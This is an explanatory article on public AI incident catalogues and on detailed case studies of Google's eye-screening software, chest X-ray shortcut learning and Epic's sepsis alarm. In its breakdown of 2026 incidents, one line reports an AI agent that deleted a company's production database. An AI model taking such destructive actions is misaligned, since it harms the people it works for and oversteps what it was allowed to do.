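# Prominent AI failures and what they have in common

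## What counts as an AI failure and who records them

An AI failure is an event in which an artificial intelligence system harms someone, or comes close to it, during *deployment*, meaning its use on real people or roads as opposed to its development and testing. For example, a self-driving car kills a pedestrian, or a face-recognition program matches a photograph to the wrong man and police arrest him. Researchers and regulators call such events *AI incidents*. Since about 2019, a few volunteers, research groups and international bodies have kept *incident catalogues*, which are public, searchable collections built mostly from news reports. These catalogues remain the main public record because few laws require anyone to report an AI failure.

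### Three definitions and one patient

As of July 2025, there was no consensus definition of an AI incident, according to Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). Their working definition divides incidents into harm events, which caused real-world damage, and *near misses*, which could have caused damage but did not.

The AI Incident Database (AIID), run by a small American non-profit called the Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts both. It covers any alleged "harm or near harm event" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part. The editors record what public sources claim, and *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) warns researchers not to read an entry as a finding of liability or technical cause.

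The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, is stricter. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event that causes actual harm, meaning injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An event that "could plausibly lead" to such harm counts as an AI hazard instead. The third catalogue, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), takes submissions from the public, as the AIID does. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), AIAAIC defines an incident as a sudden, publicly known event that amounts to a crisis, emergency, loss or disruption and that causes or could cause harm.

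The same event can count as an incident in one database but not in another. In February 2026 an alert, reportedly AI-generated, flagged a dialysis patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It nearly led staff to give intravenous fluid, which is risky for someone whose kidneys cannot get rid of it, but a clinician stepped in. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists the event as Incident 1374. It qualifies for the AIID because a person outside the software prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a factory robot that is moving dangerously. If a worker cuts the power, that is near harm, but if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, it usually is not. Under the OECD's definitions, the sepsis alert is a hazard at most because nobody came to harm, so a researcher who filters the OECD's monitor for incidents will not see it. AIAAIC's wording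 includes potential harm, but its term "crisis" is a poor fit for one averted treatment.

The OECD's hazard class also covers much more than near misses. The OECD monitor classifies a story about funding for AI-enabled weapons as a hazard because the weapons could plausibly injure someone later, even though no particular person had come close to injury.

If the same alert had misfired for forty dialysis patients over a year, that could count as one incident or forty. The AIID has a category for repeats called the *variant*, a distinct event with the same system, similar causes and similar harms. But editors also combine a long episode into a single record when the sources treat it as one story. For example, Incident 101 covers the whole Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children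 went into foster care and the government resigned. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) discusses the choice between one umbrella record and a record for each family, and does not claim to have resolved it. In a simple count, the scandal and the case of the dialysis patient who never got the fluid are therefore one incident each.

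### From news story to numbered record

In August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported on a woman who had agreed to let AI software transcribe her appointment with a urologist. The software added to her medical record a false claim that she used psychedelic mushrooms. By mid-September the AIID's home page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, listed the story as report 7975, attached to Incident 1695.

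The database is organised into reports and incidents. A report is a source document, and whoever submits it fills in a form with the article's address, headline, author, dates and full text. An incident is the editors' own short account of what happened, and it can have any number of reports. If the patient sues, or a regulator investigates the software, those stories will be added to Incident 1695 as reports rather than numbered as new incidents.

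Before assigning an event a number, an editor searches for an existing record of it and then applies five tests. The record needs a specific event, an identifiable AI system, a causal role for that system, harm or credible near harm beyond ordinary inconvenience, and at least one adequate source. For the causal test, the editor considers whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. The answer is easy for the transcription software but harder when a person had the chance to catch the mistake. Atherton and McGregor state explicitly that the system need not be the only cause or even the main one. The editor then writes a cautious title (the one for 1695 includes "Reportedly"), a description of about 500 characters, and entries for the developer, the deployer, the harmed party and the system.

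Submissions that describe a danger but no event count as "issues". *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced this category after such submissions had piled up in the review queue for two years.

Very few people record AI failures. The AI Incident Database's *About* page credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) puts the database's total at 1,460 at about the same time, so he entered roughly three in five. The paper also reports that most contributors submit passively, sending in failures they happen to read about.

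### Labels for harm and labels for cause

Once an incident has a number, outside groups can label it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, labels incidents by the harm involved. Its annotators separate tangible harm, which requires observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm, such as a violation of rights. They also mark whether the harm happened, nearly happened or might yet happen. According to the AI Incident Database's page on these labels, *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, two people classify each incident independently before a peer review. Even so, public sources often don't make clear whether harm occurred. In the database's tally of 100 incidents under the first edition of the labels, 41 caused harm, 15 were near misses and 44 were unclear.

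The other set of labels, Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF), classifies incidents by cause. An annotator records what the system was for (say, face recognition), what technique it used (say, a particular kind of neural network) and what went wrong technically (say, training data that under-represented some group). The annotator also marks each label "known" or "potential", because news stories rarely contain the engineering details. For the Australian case, an annotator might record an intangible harm under CSET. Under GMF, the annotator would record transcription as the goal and would probably leave the technical failure marked "potential" unless the maker published an account of it.

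GMF is poorly suited to incidents in which nothing malfunctioned, such as a fraudster's fake video, which does harm because the software worked. Partly for that reason, and partly because labelling is slow, label coverage is limited. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET labels and 188 with GMF labels, out of more than 750, and Sidhu and colleagues report that no set of labels covers the full database. The AI Incident Tracker at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is meant to fill this gap by using language models to sort the AIID's reports under five classification schemes. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot that compared eight such models with two expert reviewers. The tracker collects no incidents of its own, so it omits any that are missing from the AIID.

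### Origins, size and changing contents

The AI failure catalogues were modelled on aviation record-keeping. American air-safety authorities keep a shared database of accidents, which involve death or substantial damage, and of incidents, in which the risk of an accident rises sharply. A cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out is an incident, but if it burns someone it is an accident. The AI catalogues use "incident" more broadly, to include fatal cases. McGregor (2020), in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, the paper that introduced the AIID, partly credits aviation's record-keeping for an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970. McGregor also drew on the list of publicly known software vulnerabilities, where every flaw gets a number that anyone can cite.

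Before that, Catherine Olsson, Patrick Hall and Charlie Pownall each kept a list by hand in shared documents or code repositories, and Pownall's grew into AIAAIC. McGregor complained that a product manager had to page through links to find out what had gone wrong with similar systems. The AIID opened with about 1,000 searchable reports.

By September 2026 its numbering had reached 1,697, with more than half of those numbers dating from after the middle of 2024. The pace is still rising, with 108 new numbers in the three months to January 2026, according to Atherton's winter roundup, 109 in the next roundup, and 148 in the one for May to July. The OECD monitor is far larger, mostly because it is automated. It showed about 19,027 incidents and hazards in November 2026. A commercial service scans over 150,000 news articles a day and groups them into events, and language models then filter the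 roughly 1,000 daily AI-related events for incidents and hazards.

The kinds of incidents recorded have also changed. In the AIID's early tally of 100 labelled incidents, 72 were accidents and only 4 were deliberate or expected. In Atherton's breakdown of the 109 records added between February and April 2026, the largest group, with 22 records, was scams that used deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered likenesses of real people), often to sell investments or miracle cures. Political fakes and influence operations accounted for 16 records, and sexual images and harassment for 11. Nine records involved chatbots, some of them in connection with suicides. Seven involved agents and similar tools (programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves), including one that reportedly deleted a company's production database. Another seven involved vehicles, robots and clinical devices, and seven more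 involved policing and other official decisions.

### Why the counts measure press attention

Those numbers reflect what journalists wrote about and what editors then looked for, more than where AI does the most harm. Atherton had been running concentrated searches of Balkan and south-eastern European news that spring, which helps explain the series of Croatian and Bulgarian medical deepfakes. A record may also be added years after the failure it describes. Incident 1690, for example, was added in September 2026 but is based on a Kansas television story from 2022.

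Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of steps that filter out incidents before they reach a catalogue. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as a cause, record it and pass the record to a person who reports it. Whoever runs the catalogue then has to find the report and judge it in scope. A shocking chatbot reply to an American teenager easily passes all these steps, while a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country with little English-language press probably never does.

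Duplicates, on the other hand, inflate the count. The OECD's software gathers articles for four days after an event, and a later article is likely to become a separate entry. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm in 2025 and found 77 entries. Three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general trend stories.

The paper argues more broadly that a raw count combines how readily people report a harm, how much they use the system, and how often each use does harm. It tries to separate these factors for conversations in which Americans sought support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. Matching AIID entries rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. The paper estimates that all such conversations rose from 4 million to 12 million, while those in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so the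 bad share fell from 60% to about 33%. These figures are rough because they apply OpenAI's published percentages to every company's chatbot, and the paper's own simulation gives only a 59% chance that use grew while harm per conversation did not rise. Still, a sixfold rise in entries is compatible with a product that became safer per use but did more harm in total because more people used it. Similarly, the OECD's count of incidents has risen, but incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news.

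### Six terms from statistics

Catalogues rarely explain why a system failed. To understand why, readers need to know how a model can do well in testing but badly afterwards.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was built and tested on and the data it receives in use. For example, a transcription model might get 98% of words right in quiet rooms and 70% in noisy ones. If 95% of the test recordings come from quiet rooms, it scores about 97%. In a clinic where half the rooms are noisy, the same model scores 84%. *External validation*, a test on data from a place or time that the developers did not use, can expose the drop before anyone relies on the model.

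A *proxy target* is a measurable quantity that a model predicts in place of the thing its users care about. For example, a city that wants to find its worst roads might predict pothole complaints. Suppose two streets have 20 potholes each, but residents report half of them on the first street and a tenth on the second. A model that predicts complaints perfectly will predict 10 for the first street and 2 for the second, and will rank the first as five times as urgent. Testing the model's accuracy against complaints can't reveal this error, because its predictions match the complaints.

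The *base rate* is how common the predicted event is among all the cases scored, and *positive predictive value* is the share of a model's alarms that are correct. Positive predictive value depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients (2%) have a disease, and an alarm detects 80% of them (16) but also goes off for 10% of the 980 healthy patients (98). Only 16 of the 114 alarms, or 14%, are correct. If 20% of the patients had the disease, 67% of the alarms would be correct. In general, with base rate *b*, detection rate *s* and false-alarm rate *f*, positive predictive value is *sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

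*AUROC*, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", is the figure developers most like to quote for a model that scores risk. It is the chance that the model gives a random true case a higher score than a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two sick patients score 0.9 and 0.4, and three healthy ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The sick patient has the higher score in five of the six sick–healthy pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If there were ten healthy patients at each healthy score instead of one, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but an alarm set to go off above 0.35 would be right two times in twelve instead of two times in three. A model with a good AUROC can therefore raise so many false alarms that staff soon learn to ignore them.

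### How the cases were chosen

The nine cases and pairs of cases below come mainly from medicine, driving and policing. They are not a representative sample of the catalogues, where a new entry in 2026 is more likely to be a fake advertisement, so they cannot show how often AI fails. Each is included because it left a public record detailed enough to reconstruct what the system did, had consequences for people or in law, and failed in a way the others did not.

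## Google's eye-screening software in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina. It can blind people with diabetes if nobody catches it early, so health services regularly photograph patients' retinas, and trained graders check the pictures for blocked or leaking vessels. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only about 200 retinal specialists. Its health ministry wants to screen 60% of those patients, but *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography* cites a 2017 report that put coverage at around 50%. Google had a neural network that graded such photographs as well as specialists did. In Thai clinics, it was still accurate when it gave a grade, but it gave no grade for more than a fifth of the photographs, and at first every ungraded photograph led to a referral.

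### The laboratory result

*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google built the network. The team collected 128,175 photographs from the United States and India and paid 54 American ophthalmologists and senior trainees to grade them for severity. In training, the network computes a grade from a photograph's pixels. An optimisation program then compares that grade with the doctors' and slightly adjusts the network's 22 million parameters to reduce the error. After many passes through the collection, the network can grade new photographs. The team did not program in a description of a haemorrhage, and it acknowledged that it did not know exactly which features the network used.

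The network had to detect "referable" disease, meaning at least moderate retinopathy, or deposits near the centre of the retina that suggest swelling there. Moderate disease is the cut-off because patients then need closer follow-up than a yearly check. The network had an AUROC of 0.991 on 8,788 American photographs and 0.990 on 1,745 French ones, which came from hospitals that had supplied no training data. At the more sensitive of its two settings, which suits screening, it caught 97.5% of referable cases in the American set and wrongly flagged 6.6% of the rest.

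Those figures cover only photographs that were good enough to grade. The team had first removed 1,158 of 9,946 American photographs, or 12%, as not fully gradable. A secondary analysis put them back and counted an unreadable photograph as a reason for referral. At the network's stricter setting, this raised the share of photographs flagged from 9% to 23%. The 2016 paper reported this effect, but Gulshan and colleagues left it out of the abstract. Three years later, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared an algorithm of this kind with human graders on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's screening programme, again all gradable.

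### Eleven clinics

Beede, Baylor and colleagues studied the software in 11 Thai clinics over eight months (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). They visited regularly, interviewed nurses and watched them photograph patients' eyes.

Under the old system, nurses made a first assessment. They emailed normal-looking photographs to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks and typically got answers one to two weeks later. If a photograph looked abnormal, some nurses sent it by instant message and waited hours or days for a reply. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the whole process could take up to ten weeks, while the software could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. When the software worked, it sped up screening. Some nurses also hoped that its results would convince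 doctors who dismissed their readings, and Beede and colleagues quote one as saying, "They don't believe us."

But nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in rooms with unsuitable lighting. A retinal camera takes its picture through the pupil, which narrows in bright light, so photographs taken in a bright room can easily come out dark. Google had designed the software to reject photographs below a quality threshold, and it rejected more than a fifth of the nurses' photographs. Nurses sometimes lost time retaking or editing them. The software also had to upload each photograph to remote servers, and several clinics had slow internet connections. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., but "for the first two hours we could only screen 10 patients."

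Under the study's original rules, a patient whose photograph the software rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. This was hard for people who had no car or could not easily take time off work, and it frustrated nurses who thought the eye looked healthy.

The recorded harm is therefore wasted journeys, lost work and worry, not missed disease. The researchers responded by having eye specialists review refused photographs alongside the patient's medical records before anyone made a referral (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*).

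### What the test sets left out

Tests on stored photographs could not have revealed most of this. The files were already on the developers' computers, so nobody measured how long a clinic would need to upload one. The share of unreadable photographs was nearly twice as high in Thai clinics as in the American set, which reflected the rooms, cameras and staff of American screening sites. This is a case of distribution shift. The main accuracy figures also excluded rejected photographs. A network that rejects more photographs can maintain or even improve its sensitivity because the hardest ones drop out of the calculation.

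Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 8% of whom have referable disease, and the network performs as it did on the American photographs. If the network can grade everyone, the clinic refers about 139 people, 56% of whom have the disease. If the network rejects the photographs of 200 patients at random and the clinic refers them all, the total rises to about 311, of whom only 25% have the disease. The network's sensitivity and false-alarm rate are the same in both cases.

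The MIT Technology Review article attributes the refusals partly to training on high-quality scans, but that is probably not the whole explanation. A quarter of the 2016 training photographs that doctors assessed for quality were not fully gradable, and Google trained the network to recognise such pictures. Refusing them is also safer than guessing. The software worked as its designers intended, and the mistake was to make patients bear the consequences of a refusal. Regulators had no rule against that. Google had the European safety mark that covers Thailand, but according to the same article, the standards for such approvals focus mainly on accuracy and do not explicitly require better outcomes for patients.

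### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

The Thai software flagged photographs it could not read, but other medical models have given confident answers based on a *shortcut*, a feature that accompanies the disease in the training data but is not a sign of it.

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, tested this with 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. They trained a model on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new patients from those two places, but 0.815 on patients from Indiana. Oddly, it also did worse on Mount Sinai patients alone (0.805) and on NIH patients alone (0.733) than on the two groups together.

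The explanation is that about 34% of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, against 1% of the NIH ones. Most sick patients in the mixed test set therefore came from Mount Sinai, and most healthy ones from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. A second network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of X-rays from the two sites, partly from the metal token that technicians place in the picture to mark left or right.

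To test whether models exploit this, Zech and colleagues assembled five training groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and the groups differed only in how those cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC at the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
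| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The model that scored highest at its own hospitals scored lowest in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. Models trained at a single hospital also showed no significant drop in Indiana. But the pattern across the five groups is hard to explain without the shortcut.

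During the COVID-19 pandemic, many research teams unintentionally made it very easy for models to learn shortcuts, by taking X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of everyone else from another. Any consistent difference between the sources then predicted the disease perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model. Their positive cases were 408 X-rays from published figures and websites, and their negative cases came from the NIH's collection of 112,120. On X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, the model lost half of its predictive performance.

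DeGrave and colleagues then edited the X-rays to find out why. When they swapped the left-right markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays, the model's odds of COVID-19 for the uninfected patient rose about a millionfold, far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top edge of the picture also raised the odds. A model trained on the Spanish X-rays, where infected and uninfected patients came from one region, also did badly on outside data. DeGrave and colleagues warn that even external validation can miss a shortcut. If infected patients are positioned differently from others at the new hospital too, a model that relies on positioning will still score well there.

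The systematic review *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (2020) searched for every model that used chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict its course. It found 2,212 studies from the first nine months of 2020, narrowed them to 415, and kept 61 after a quality check (62 in the final version). None of the models was of potential clinical use. Healthcare in Europe's *Machine learning for Covid-19 diagnosis promising but still too flawed* gives the example of a model that was useful only for telling children from adults, because children were much less likely to have the disease. VentureBeat's *Major flaws found in machine learning for COVID-19 diagnosis* reports that some teams merged public datasets containing copies of the same images, and that only one in five models came with shared code.

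Better data helps, up to a point. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found tell-tale differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public dataset that computer scientists put together, but not in three that medical professionals curated. But *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports a COVID-19 model whose AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.67 on a second set of patients from the same institution.

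### Accuracy and refusals in later use

Gulshan and colleagues tried to prevent the network from learning shortcuts by using photographs from hundreds of clinics and several types of camera. Results from Thai patients suggest that it was mostly detecting the disease. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports on 7,651 patients at nine Thai primary care sites, where regional retina specialists also read every photograph as a safeguard. The software caught 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists. Both raised false alarms on about 4.5% of the other patients.

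The software still rejected 8% to 39% of photographs in this study, according to *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, a 2026 review in Retinal Physician. The study sites referred 31.5% of patients, for eye disease, unreadable photographs or poor eyesight. The results came out in 2022, but the study ran from December 2018 to March 2020, before Beede and colleagues published their findings, so it did not test a redesigned system. In a 2022 commentary, *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, Yuan and Lee pointed out that slow connections and camera problems still had no validated solution. They also considered it unproven that instant results led more patients to attend their referrals.

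Google later extended the software to other countries, and Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* gives a total of more than 200,000 patients screened. That total doesn't show how many photographs the software rejected or how many patients got treatment in time. Poor photographs are a problem for this kind of screening elsewhere too. A doctor cited by the medical news site MDedge, in an article on AI screening in primary care, said that photographers need monitoring as well as initial training to avoid unreadable pictures, and called the problem "fixable".

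There is better evidence that on-the-spot screening can help patients. In a randomised trial that Retinal Physician cites, every young person with diabetes who was offered AI screening at an ordinary appointment completed the eye examination, compared with 22% of those who got a standard referral to an eye-care provider.

The same review describes a 2025 comparison of eight commercial systems on 201,438 past screening visits in north-east London. The systems caught between 95.8% and 99.5% of cases of the most advanced retinopathy, while first-line human graders caught 96.4%. But the false-alarm rate for patients with no visible disease ranged from 4.3% to 61.4%. If used across England, the best system would take 77% of visits off the human graders' workload and the worst 26%. The comparison again used stored photographs, from a programme that widens patients' pupils with eye drops, so it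 is weak evidence of how the systems would perform in a badly lit clinic with a slow connection. In the English model, though, a human grader checks everything the software flags before the patient has to travel, much as specialists did in the Thai study after Beede and colleagues changed the rules.

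## The Epic sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. It affects about 1.7 million Americans each year and kills up to 270,000 of them, according to *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, a 2026 paper. In 2018 Epic Systems released a model to warn hospital staff of sepsis early. More than half of American hospitals use Epic's record-keeping software, and hundreds of them turned the model on with little independent evidence that it worked. When researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's patients, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and about seven in eight of its alarms were false.

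Doctors treat sepsis with antibiotics and intravenous fluid. The paper on trainees cites a rise in deaths of about 8% for each hour of delay, while *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) gives 4%. But the signs of sepsis, such as fever, a fast pulse and low blood pressure, have many other causes. Karandeep Singh, one of the leaders of the Michigan study, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that doctors can be certain of sepsis afterwards but often not "when it's unfolding". Federal agencies also judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, which gives administrators another reason to want an alarm.

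### How the model scored patients

Epic built the original model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. It uses a patient's age, existing illnesses, vital signs, laboratory results, medications and procedures, all already in the electronic record. The model is a penalised logistic regression. The software multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total *z* into a probability, 1/(1 + e^−*z*). During fitting, the penalty discourages large weights so that the model relies less on chance patterns in the training records.

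Suppose a patient's total is −3, which converts to a 5% probability of sepsis. If a doctor then orders an antibiotic and the order adds 1 to the total, the probability rises to 12%, even though the patient's condition has not changed.

Every 15 to 20 minutes, the software recalculates the score, which ranges from 0 to 100. Each hospital chooses the score that sets off an alarm. Michigan's operations committee chose 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8 (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*).

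### The Michigan test

Singh's team published its external validation in June 2021. It covered 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019, and 2,552 of them (7%) involved sepsis under criteria close to those of the federal health agencies. The team counted only scores from before the patient met those criteria. The model's AUROC was 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic's information sheet listed 0.76 to 0.83.

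At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations. It found 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (33%) and missed the other 1,709. Only 12% of its alarms were correct, and the other 6,128 were false. If the hospital had flagged the same number of patients at random, about 7% of the alarms would have been correct, so the model did only slightly better than chance.

Many of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged were also already getting treatment. Only 183 had not received antibiotics promptly, meaning before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. The trade magazine Healthcare Innovation reported that 60% of the 1,709 patients the model missed got prompt antibiotics anyway, which leaves roughly 680 who did not. The model therefore flagged about one in five of the sepsis patients whose antibiotics were late, with one such patient for every 38 alarms.

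### Billing codes and doctors' orders

Singh attributed much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures to how Epic had labelled its training records. The company counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it. Hospitals and departments bill differently, and a case that nobody recognised would probably not be billed as sepsis. Epic also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model was therefore trained to predict a doctor's recognition of sepsis as a proxy for the illness itself, and that recognition can come hours after the illness begins or not at all.

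Including antibiotic orders among the inputs made this worse. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the alarm then alerts the doctor to a condition they already suspect. A test on stored records counts that alarm as a success.

Kamran and colleagues measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such cases. They used 77,582 Michigan hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, of which 4.9% involved sepsis. They scored the model three times, each time removing more of the late predictions. The strictest test removed all predictions made after the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture (a test for bacteria in the blood) or a lactate measurement (which helps doctors judge how severe sepsis is).

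| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any order suggesting that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the strictest test, the model did no better than guessing, and its share of correct alarms equaled the base rate. This matters for most patients, because in 85% of sepsis cases staff placed one of those orders before the patient met the criteria. The result also helps explain the strong performance reported by some other hospitals, which had counted predictions from the entire stay.

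The score may also have fallen partly because the record contains less information of every kind early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 laboratory and medication orders when treatment started, against 79 when they met the criteria. To check this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but ignored doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. So more than half of the Epic model's drop could be because sepsis is harder to predict that early, and the rest is probably because the model depended on what doctors had already done.

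### Epic's reply

Epic said the Michigan team had picked a low threshold, suitable for a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do before using the model. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that the company also pointed to the 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed" and said its customers had full access to information about the model.

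The point about the 183 patients is fair, since earlier antibiotics might have saved some of them. The threshold argument is weaker, because a higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms but also missed more than the 67% of cases that the model already missed. The AUROC does not depend on the threshold, because it measures how well the scores rank patients.

Singh conceded that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and said that the two sides had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. A later study of a Boston-area hospital group by Dutta and colleagues shows how much such a choice can matter. They counted 2,366, 3,881 or 5,832 sepsis cases among the same 198,494 patient encounters, depending on which of three standard definitions they used. Part of the disagreement over the Epic model was therefore about what to count. But hospitals buy early-warning systems to treat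 patients sooner, and a definition that dates sepsis from when the doctor acts is wrong for that purpose.

Tests elsewhere mostly gave results similar to Michigan's. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled outside tests of several Epic models. Its 22 studies came from 34 sites, and only some concerned sepsis. According to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*, the sepsis model's average AUROC was 0.65, below the range of uncertainty around Epic's own figure. Epic replied that the studies mostly covered its first generation of models.

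The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to a study of nine hospitals summarised in the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. At such hospitals, many patients without sepsis look almost as ill as those with it. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues tested the model in two county emergency departments for *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024). They found that 7.6% of alarms were correct and that half of the alarms for septic patients came after sepsis had begun.

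### Did patients do better?

An inaccurate alarm could still save lives if it made staff look at the right patients a little sooner. Cull and colleagues (2023) compared patients before and after a hospital introduced an alert based on the Epic model, and found that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%. Dutta and colleagues consider the study at high risk of bias. It identified sepsis from billing codes, and staff who are watching for sepsis tend to diagnose milder cases. Suppose 20 of 100 patients diagnosed with sepsis die. If staff then diagnose 80 mild cases as well, and 2 of those patients die, the death rate falls from 20% to 12% even though no one's treatment has improved.

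Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that linked the model to a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. Kamran and colleagues, however, cite a study in which patients got antibiotics no sooner when their hospital used the model.

A study of another vendor-built sepsis model, for children, suggests that what staff do after an alarm may matter as much as the model's accuracy. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two emergency departments where an alert prompted staff to quickly assess the child together. The model was less accurate than its vendor had reported, but after the hospitals introduced it, children with sepsis received their first fluids about 17 minutes sooner and antibiotics about 10 minutes sooner, though the difference for antibiotics was of borderline statistical significance.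 Deaths within 30 days fell from 6% to 4%, which could be due to chance.

### Alert fatigue

*Alert fatigue* sets in when staff get so many false alarms that they ignore correct ones too. A Michigan clinician who rechecked a patient every time the score exceeded 6 would have needed 109 checks to find one person who developed sepsis within the next four hours, according to Healthcare Innovation. The 2021 study inferred the risk of fatigue from such counts and did not measure how often staff ignored an alarm. But the 2026 paper on trainee doctors reports that many found sepsis alerts disruptive and unhelpful.

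The problem became acute in the spring of 2020. Michigan turned off the alarms in April, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses complained that there were too many. Researchers then counted alarms at 24 hospitals in the three weeks before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alarm on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, EHRIntelligence reported, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Distribution shift may have caused the increase, since Epic had trained the model on records from before the pandemic. But the remaining patients were also sicker, so some of the extra alarms may have been justified. Justified or not, the extra alarms burdened nurses, who had little time to respond.

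### The revised model

According to Becker's Hospital Review, Epic started work on a new version in February 2021, which was before the Michigan results came out. Epic released it in 2022. The new version uses gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the ones before it. Hospitals can retrain it on their own records. Epic also replaced billing codes with a clinical definition called Sepsis-3, which requires suspected infection and worsening organ function.

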